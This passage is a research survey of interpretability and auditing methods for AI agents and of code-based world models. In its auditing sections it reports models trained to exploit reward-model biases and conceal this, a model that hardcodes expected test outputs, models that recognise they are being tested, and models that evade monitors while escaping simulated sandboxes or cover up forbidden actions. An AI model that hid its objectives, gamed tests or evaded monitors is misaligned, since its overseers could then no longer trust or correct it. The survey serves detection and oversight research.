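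An agent may not follow a plan found inside its network. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network alone represents future moves and uses them to choose its next move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, although this depends heavily on the position.

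Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested which move the network would choose if its computation stopped early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given point and passed the result to the part that selects moves. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the full network chose a different one. Some of the missed moves were immediate checkmates.

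The look-ahead still worked in these positions, even though the network chose the wrong move. Probes could identify the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and cutting the connection that carries this information made the correct first move less likely. The network's estimate of who would win also favoured the correct move over the chosen one in 97.0% of cases. The training target doesn't explain the mistakes either, since it would have given the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average.

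The network's late layers shifted towards safer moves, but many of the correct moves were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong because of this shift. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit didn't only uncover suppressed answers but also made the network more aggressive, which tends to help in puzzles.

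### Three parts in one network

The Sokoban network is a policy, but it also contains part of a world model. The kernels that extend its routes encode where each push would move a box, and the negative values at walls rule out impossible moves. The strength of a route also works somewhat like a Q-value, because it determines which of two routes the network selects.

This strength does not always favor shorter routes, although the reward does, because training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter. Normally, a shorter route reaches the target first and the network chooses it, so ordinary play hides the difference. The team found this mismatch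 with the objective by reading the policy, though the example is a single artificial level and the error is harmless.

Reading such a policy can therefore mean reading a plan, a partial world model and something like a goal at once, with no clean boundary between them. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) also argues that a model-free agent's value estimates contain an implicit world model, based on how they respond to changing one detail of a scene at a time in the survival game Crafter. Letcher and Fellows (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) prove that sufficiently capable agents must encode a world model under certain conditions. However, decoding the current state is not enough to show that such a model predicts correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World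 Models*, demonstrate this with a model whose probes remain perfectly accurate while its predictions go wrong.

Similar probes give less precise results in a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid described in text. From its activations, they decoded an approximate map of the grid, including the goal's location, and plans several moves long. Longer plans were easier to decode before the model wrote out its reasoning. Afterwards, the activations mostly reflected the next move.

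These tasks gave the researchers unusual advantages. The maze network has only 3.5 million parameters, the games supply exact labels for walls, boxes and positions, and people chose the concepts to look for. Even so, 21 of the 96 channels in the Sokoban network have no clear interpretation. An agent that handles email or writes software has no agreed list of concepts, like squares and directions, to probe for. The Sokoban probes were also trained on what the agent went on to do in recorded games, so this method has no examples from which to learn to detect a goal that the agent never acts on during recording.

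## Auditing language-model agents

Auditors search a language-model agent for behaviour its developers did not intend, often hoping to find a hidden objective. They have no agreed list of concepts to probe for, so they combine several methods. They can read the reasoning the agent writes before it acts, look for recurring features in its activations, or have another network turn the activations into text.

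### Written reasoning

A model produces its written reasoning, or chain of thought, from the task and everything the agent has seen so far. A person or another model can read this text as it appears, without access to the weights. If an agent writes that it will change a failing test instead of fixing the code, a monitor can stop it before it does.

To check whether the reasoning is faithful, researchers change something that might influence the answer, for example by adding a note to the prompt that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing steps.

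Evidence from late 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the same trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), and found that models had also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which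 a model learns to predict text. If that relation holds, stronger base models will tend to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Most of this evidence concerns what models can do, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write down its steps. The Institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace reading those steps. Detecting misbehaviour from actions alone is also getting harder. When the Institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

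### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, which Movva and colleagues used to compare answers, can also describe a model's own activations. Its input is an activation $h$ from one layer at one token. Its output is a short list of active features and their strengths, from which it rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, $f_i$ is the feature's strength and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ while keeping most of the strengths at zero. To name a feature, a person or another model looks at the passages where it is strongest and describes what they have in common.

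The reconstruction error measures how much of the activation the features leave out, but it doesn't test whether the features are named correctly. For example, a feature might be named "programming contest" because the passages that most activate it all come from programming contests, even though it responds to any text that specifies an input format. To test the name, researchers can check whether the feature also activates on other texts that specify an input format, or add $d_i$ to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the name.

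### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It takes an activation and a question, such as "What is the user's job?", and answers in words. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know from the text that produced the activation. For example, if a conversation starts with instructions to talk like a pirate, the oracle might receive an activation from later in the conversation and learn to identify the pirate instruction.

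Researchers can check the oracle's accuracy on new questions of the same type. They can't do this for the question an auditor most wants answered, such as what the model is hiding, because nobody knows the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this reliance on known answers as a core limitation. The oracle also has its own knowledge, so a plausible reply may not come from the activation at all.

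### Natural language autoencoders

The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic doesn't need known answers. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor sees only $z$ and produces an estimate of the activation, $\hat{h}(z)$. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer with the reward

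$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

so an explanation earns more when the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. Both parts first practise on summaries of text, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, and a penalty for drifting from that starting point helps keep the explanations in readable English.

A reconstruction score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect recovery. Training on summaries gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

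The team also tested whether explanations describe something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began with someone grabbing a carrot. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Although the edit worked only about half the time, the result is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme.

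Explanations also contain false details, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. For example, the explanation of a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king who isn't in the passage. The team therefore reads explanations for their themes and trusts claims more when they recur at neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model that saw only the explanations answered questions about the original texts with 79% to 86% accuracy and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet for every autoencoder, the original text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the explanations.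 When the researchers trained three autoencoders of their own, confabulation and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

The test compares each claim with the text, not with the model's computation, so that share doesn't measure how often claims about the network are false. The first line of the couplet never mentions a rabbit, so a correct claim that the model plans to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported. Other errors can't be explained this way. Given a text that states a performer's real name, one explanation offered three different names, all invented.

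The reward allows this because reconstruction shows that an explanation identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly, as Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "King Rupert" for passages about medieval dynasties and "Queen Maud" for modern ones. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover the activations well, even if no passage mentioned either person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test of a similar system whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes still classified the same activations better.

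The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues show that, with activations scaled to length 1, the lowest average error an explanation can achieve is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the error is 2. An explanation that correctly narrows the options to left or right leaves two opposite directions, whose average is also zero. The error is still 2, and the verbalizer gains nothing.

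The team's alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "up" and "right", knowing that the answer is "left" or "right" is enough to identify it as "right". In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness and limited the growth of confabulation, though it still doesn't reward a claim for being true.

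### A model trained to exploit its reward model

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to conceal. They trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to hide this when asked about it. The model also exploited biases that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

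Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the objective.

This result doesn't isolate the value of reading activations, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The data was also unusually revealing, since it included documents describing the biases the model exploited. If a hidden objective arose by accident, the training data might not describe it.

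Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same model to test automated auditors, which are language models that investigate by themselves. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the cause of the behaviour more often than those using baseline methods, and could succeed without the training data. This is stronger evidence that activations can help reveal a hidden objective.

### AuditBench

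Testing on a single model can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The team taught each behaviour in two ways, through conversations that demonstrated it or through invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train each resulting model not to confess. One had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other also penalised confessions.

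The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In every configuration, it could chat with the target model and set the target's instructions. One configuration gave it only these abilities, and each of the other 12 added one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Each configuration had 16 runs per target.

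Black-box tools work only with prompts and outputs, while white-box tools read or change activations. Three of the black-box tools use unusual prompts:

- Prefilling forces the target's answer to begin with chosen words.
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message.
- Text completion removes the chat format and has the target continue a piece of text.

In the scaffolded versions of these tools, another language model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the investigator the results.

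| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (default) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools helped only on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models whose training had penalised confessions, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

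The best black-box tool also depended heavily on the target. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, perhaps because continuing a text led them to reproduce what they had read. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and were penalised for confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind of model future ones will resemble, and that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

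The comparison also put some white-box tools at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoders and activation oracles read activations only from 50 generic prompts, while the scaffolded tools generated varied prompts and could take hints from the investigator. If a model behaves differently only with Anthropic researchers, generic prompts may not activate anything relevant. No white-box tool helped find that behaviour, but scaffolded user sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the targets wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

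The team had also tuned its tools only on models with the milder training against confession, which may partly explain the poor results on the other models. Those results therefore don't establish a limit on what activations can reveal.

### When the evidence doesn't help

Some tools produced useful evidence without helping the investigator succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

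The investigator often used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, it never tried it. When it prefilled the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it supplies varied prompts, which the investigator would otherwise have to find itself.

Misleading output also drew the investigator away from better approaches. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

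The hardest step was often turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder provided a relevant clue, features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The same problem occurred with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

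Clues could also help the investigator as intended. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with features related to AI governance, which prompted it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two scaffolded black-box tools. In the run described in detail, the investigator used the features to decide where to look and confirmed the behaviour with ordinary questions. Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable investigator might narrow the gap.

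### A web agent that invents buttons

Unlike a planted behaviour, an ordinary failure may not have a known cause. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it used live websites. At each step the agent had to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box on a page that had none.

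A probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether the agent would invent an action before it wrote anything, scoring 0.80 where 0.5 is guessing. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect, so the direction depended on the prompt's format as well as on the error.

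The team had less success explaining the errors. Adjusting selected parts of the network fixed at most 8.9% of them, and existing sparse autoencoders gave no interpretable features for the decision. Patching, the method Nadaf used on reward models, works best with two prompts that differ in only one respect, but two steps of a web task can differ in their page, goal and history. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen. This produced an invented action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then diverged. An overseer could use these results to detect the errors, but not to fix them reliably or fully explain why the agent invents buttons.

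### What developers found in their own models

A model may behave well on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues caution that such an edit can have side effects, so more work is needed to show that the change came from reduced awareness.

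In 2026, readings of model activations helped explain failures as well as detect them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its activations contained references to the other language well before the model wrote in it. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

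The readings also showed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, but the signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the team made the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and analyses of destructive actions, cover-ups and awareness of tests. In the training transcripts, the readings showed unwritten reasoning about how a grader would score the model.

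These cases show that activations can reveal information missing from a model's written reasoning. They don't show how often readings of activations miss faults, because no one has a complete list of a deployed model's faults to compare the readings with.

### Why two teams changed course

For years, interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks by splitting them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. Taufeeque and colleagues did much of this for a small network that plays Sokoban. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". They choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

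Progress towards full reverse-engineering had disappointed some researchers. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and networks could compensate when researchers disabled a part. They also considered agents harder to analyse than models that give a single answer, because agents call tools and produce long chains of reasoning.

In 2024, Nanda and colleagues improved the reconstruction error and sparsity of their sparse autoencoders, but couldn't tell from these measures how useful the improvements were. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the best method used a direction computed from a single pair of prompts. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody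 thought to look for.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring models. Another is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why the systems had acted this way.

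Critics of the pragmatic approach think it may discourage the research that matters most. In a comment under the DeepMind post, one reader argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs from their expected uses, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could also reduce the risks of AI substantially.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, makes a different objection, that judging interpretability methods only by whether they beat black-box ones will select for methods that raise a score, even if they explain little. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose explanations nobody can trace to a particular part of the activation.

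The disagreement depends partly on how well measurable tasks represent the faults that matter. Nanda and colleagues concede that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. AuditBench can measure how often an investigator finds a planted behaviour, but not whether it would find a kind of fault nobody thought to plant. A complete account of a network would in principle cover that fault too.

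No one has such an account of a large language model, and Nanda and colleagues see no sign that one is close. They don't rule one out, but they want researchers to judge reverse-engineering by the same practical results as other methods. Partial accounts can already produce such results in small networks, as Taufeeque and colleagues showed when they repaired the Sokoban network.

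## World models written as programs or causal rules

Taufeeque and colleagues had to work backwards from a network's weights to find how it represents the effect of pushing a box. An agent can instead keep this knowledge in a program. Writing such programs by hand is slow, but language models can now do it. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes a simulator of the environment, and a conventional planner uses it to search for good actions.

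The language model could also predict each next state itself instead of writing code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of both approaches, explains that code has the advantage of giving the same answer every time and letting people inspect, replay and test it separately from the model that wrote it.

### What the program contains

In WorldCoder, a state is a set of objects, each with a name, a position and other fields, such as whether a door is locked. The transition function and the reward function are separate pieces of code, so an overseer can read the rules of the environment separately from the goal, and a developer can change the goal without rewriting the rules.

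Each rule is causal in the simple sense that it specifies when an action changes something and what it changes. The model is factored if each rule affects only a few fields. A reader can then check the rules for doors without also reading the rules for boxes.

### One wrong rule and the move that refutes it

Take an invented corridor with squares numbered 0 to 5 and walls at 0 and 5. A robot starts on square 1, a box is on square 3, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit on square 4. WorldCoder's loop would run as follows:

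1. The agent makes some random moves and records each state, action, next state and reward.
2. A language model reads a sample of these records and writes a program.
3. The system runs the program on every record.
4. If a prediction is wrong, the language model receives the program and the failed record and corrects the code.
5. Once the program fits, the planner uses it to choose moves. Each new record goes back to step 3.

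Suppose the robot makes seven random moves, none of which pushes the box against a wall, and the language model writes this transition function:

```python
WALLS = {0, 5}

def step(robot, box, move):      # move is +1 or -1
    target = robot + move
    if target in WALLS:
        return robot, box
    if target == box:
        box = box + move
    return target, box
```

The robot starts again from square 1, and the planner finds that three moves to the right lead to the exit. The first two go as predicted and leave the robot on square 3 and the box on square 4. For the third, the program predicts that the robot will push the box into the wall, reach the exit and earn the reward. In fact, nothing moves. This record refutes the rule that a robot can always push a box, and the language model adds the missing condition:

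```python
    if target == box:
        if box + move in WALLS:
            return robot, box
        box = box + move
```

Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, score a program on $N$ records by how often it correctly predicts the next state $s'$, the reward $r$ and whether the task has ended, $d$:

$$A = \frac{1}{3N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big([\hat{s}'_i = s'_i] + [\hat{r}_i = r_i] + [\hat{d}_i = d_i]\big)$$

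Each bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The faulty program gets all three predictions wrong on one record out of ten, so its accuracy is 0.9, even though this error ruins its plan for reaching the exit.

WorldCoder also requires the program to contain some route to a reward. The repaired program has none, because the box blocks the exit and the robot can't pull it away. The system would therefore search for another program that fits all ten records but makes the exit reachable, perhaps by letting the robot climb over boxes. The robot would try this, and if the attempt failed, the new record would rule that program out.

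This optimism makes exploration efficient. Tang and colleagues prove that the agent reaches its goal within $D \times (K+1)$ actions if the environment is deterministic, the planner is optimal and the true rules are among the programs it could write. $D$ is the largest number of actions needed to get from one state to another. $K$ is the size of the largest set of records in which each one can rule out a program that fits all the others. But optimism also means that some rules in the program are hopeful guesses, and a reader can't tell which ones from the code alone.

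### How much data the loop needs

WorldCoder built a working model of Sokoban from its first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder used about $15 worth of GPT-4 calls and could then act without making more. It still failed on levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner.

GPT-4's training data almost certainly included material about Sokoban, but that can't fully explain WorldCoder's result, because GPT-4 solved only about 15% of basic levels when it had to reason about each move and choose one directly. WorldCoder also learned a version of the game with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. In AlfWorld, a simulated household, it wrote more than 250 lines of code and typically needed about 20 exploratory steps to earn its first reward.

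A single program is hard to write for a more complicated game. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small programs, called experts. One expert might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2 when the player moves left on a platform, and another might make the player die on touching a skull. For each feature of the next observation, the model multiplies the experts' predictions:

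$$p(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $p_i(o)$ is the probability that expert $i$ assigns to the value $o$, and $\theta_i$ is a weight fitted to recorded play. Suppose an expert with weight 1 assigns probabilities of 0.9 to a velocity of −2 and 0.1 to a velocity of 0, while an expert with weight 0.5 assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The products are $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.40$ and $0.1 \times \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.09$, and normalizing them gives −2 a combined probability of about 82%. The method deletes experts with very low weights.

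The team tested the model with a planner on two Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns a first reward of 100 by collecting a key. PPO is a standard model-free method.

| Agent | Training steps | Pong (−21 to 21) | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | Up to 3,000 | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | Up to 3,000 | −17.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 0 |

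PoE-World and WorldCoder also started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. Both received lists of objects rather than pixels. The team had to adapt the software that produced these lists by hand for each game, so they tested only two games.

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. WorldCoder's program is easier to read, but it lets the player fly around the map and can include bullets that don't exist. A reader can check each of PoE-World's experts separately, but a prediction also depends on the weights and on every other expert that applies.

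### Planning with the program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games and five recorded plays of each. Their planner ran 1,000 simulations before each move, using Monte Carlo tree search. This method tries sequences of moves in the code world model, returning more often to those that have gone well but occasionally trying others.

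The resulting agents beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, they did about as well as a planner that used the true rules. The worst program, for gin rummy, still got more than a fifth of test transitions wrong after 500 calls to the language model, perhaps because scoring the game involves many steps.

Programs fit games with clear rules better than they fit physics. Dainese and colleagues tested 18 environments and also scored how well a planner did with each program, where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true environment. These are the averages for their method with GPT-4 Turbo:

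| Actions | Prediction accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete, such as left or right | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Continuous, such as how hard to push | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Planning with the program matched planning with the true environment only when the program was perfect. On a simplified monster-fighting game, a program with 0.71 accuracy gave a planning score of 0.31, and one with 1.00 accuracy gave a score of 1.00. Dainese and colleagues attribute much of the gap to errors at the ends of episodes. Few records show a successful attempt, so a program can be mostly accurate and still miss the reward the planner needs to find.

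Planning can also improve with almost no gain in predictive accuracy. Piriyakulkij and colleagues added constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the planner then succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts instead of 2, while the share of next observations that the model predicted exactly rose only from 30% to 31%.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares code with a language model's own predictions in a small test. Planning with a verified program scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true rules. Planning with the language model's predictions scored 0.0, below both a simple reactive rule (5.0) and random actions (3.8). The comparison was uneven, though. The language model took 86 seconds per episode, against 0.03 seconds for the program, so its planner looked only two moves ahead instead of three. The system also treated any reply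 it couldn't parse as a prediction that nothing would change.

Writing the code can still take a long time. *OPINE-World* (2026) reports 174 hours of program writing and revision for its runs on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. In one game, the program represents button presses as rearrangements of token positions, so the planner can search over positions instead of screen images.

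When a plan fails, readable code helps locate the fault. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) runs its programs both on true states and on states extracted from images, which distinguishes wrong rules from perception errors. *Mind-Studio* (2026) draws what its program predicts several steps ahead and compares the result pixel by pixel with real Atari play.

### A rule that nobody noticed was missing

These checks can find an error only in situations that they cover. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) adds a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A program without the rule could pass a test on random games with 100% accuracy. It was also right about at least 98% of the states that its own planner visited. Yet an agent that planned without the rule won 40.4% of its games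 against one that used the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both used the true rules.

If random play triggers a missing rule with probability $q$, a test of $N$ random games misses it with probability $(1-q)^N$. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the cost of playing without the rule, $c$, to get the expected harm:

$$\text{danger} = c\,(1-q)^N$$

Here $c$ is 0.091, the difference between the two win rates. With $q = 0.025$, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 200 misses it 0.6% of the time. If random play triggered the rule once in 10,000 games, a test of 200 would miss it 98% of the time.

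Models from the GPT-5 family coded the rules in the game's description but did not infer the missing rule from recorded games, even when the records showed it in use. Adding more examples did not fix the program. WorldCoder did infer how the teleporters in its environment worked, so language models can learn some rules from experience, but an overseer shouldn't assume that they will.

Testing on skilled play works better. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built by hand, a faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault, though this requires a planner that already plays well. Reading the program could also help, but mainly if the reader knows the true rules. Someone who learned the game from the code would have no reason to suspect that a tiebreak was missing.

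### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to use explicit world models to give AI systems the kind of assurance that engineers demand of aircraft and nuclear plants. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
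- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The verifier needs a world model because harm usually depends on an output's consequences, not on the output itself. The AI can remain unreadable as long as the verifier can establish that the AI's actions are safe. The world model and the specification therefore have to be transparent instead of the policy.

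A specification also differs from an ordinary reward because the AI must be able to satisfy it completely. A robot gains nothing by going beyond "never hit anyone", but it can always gain more from a reward with no upper limit.

A guarantee proved in a world model may fail in reality if the model is wrong. With the faulty corridor program, a verifier could prove that a robot that always moves right will reach the exit, even though it wouldn't in the actual corridor. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The value of $\epsilon$ must also hold in the situations the AI brings about, and Aguilar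 Martín's results show that tests on random behaviour can't establish this.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank above those. Programs written by language models could reach the upper levels if people check them thoroughly enough.

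People are especially hard to model both accurately and readably. The proposal therefore lists what a person might do without predicting which action they will choose. A model of a street could allow a pedestrian either to wait or to step out, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in both cases. This avoids false confidence, but if the list is too broad, the verifier may reject every useful policy.

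Specifications get harder to write as the AI's task gets broader. Engineers already write them for collision avoidance, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what people do with advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the possible objection that nobody could model the world accurately enough. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because people may not be able to audit an accurate model inside an AI.

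### Where the programme stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA originally planned to invest in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. It dropped that plan in November 2025 because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, and decided to expand the tools instead (ARIA, 2025).

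ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work quickly. One of its research questions is still how to extend the range of systems that people can model formally. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme will first apply the tools to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple is moving to an advisory role.

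Cybersecurity suits the approach because software follows exact rules that a verifier can work with. Success there would show that AI can greatly reduce the work of producing formal proofs, but it would be weaker evidence that anyone can build an adequate model of a hospital or an economy.

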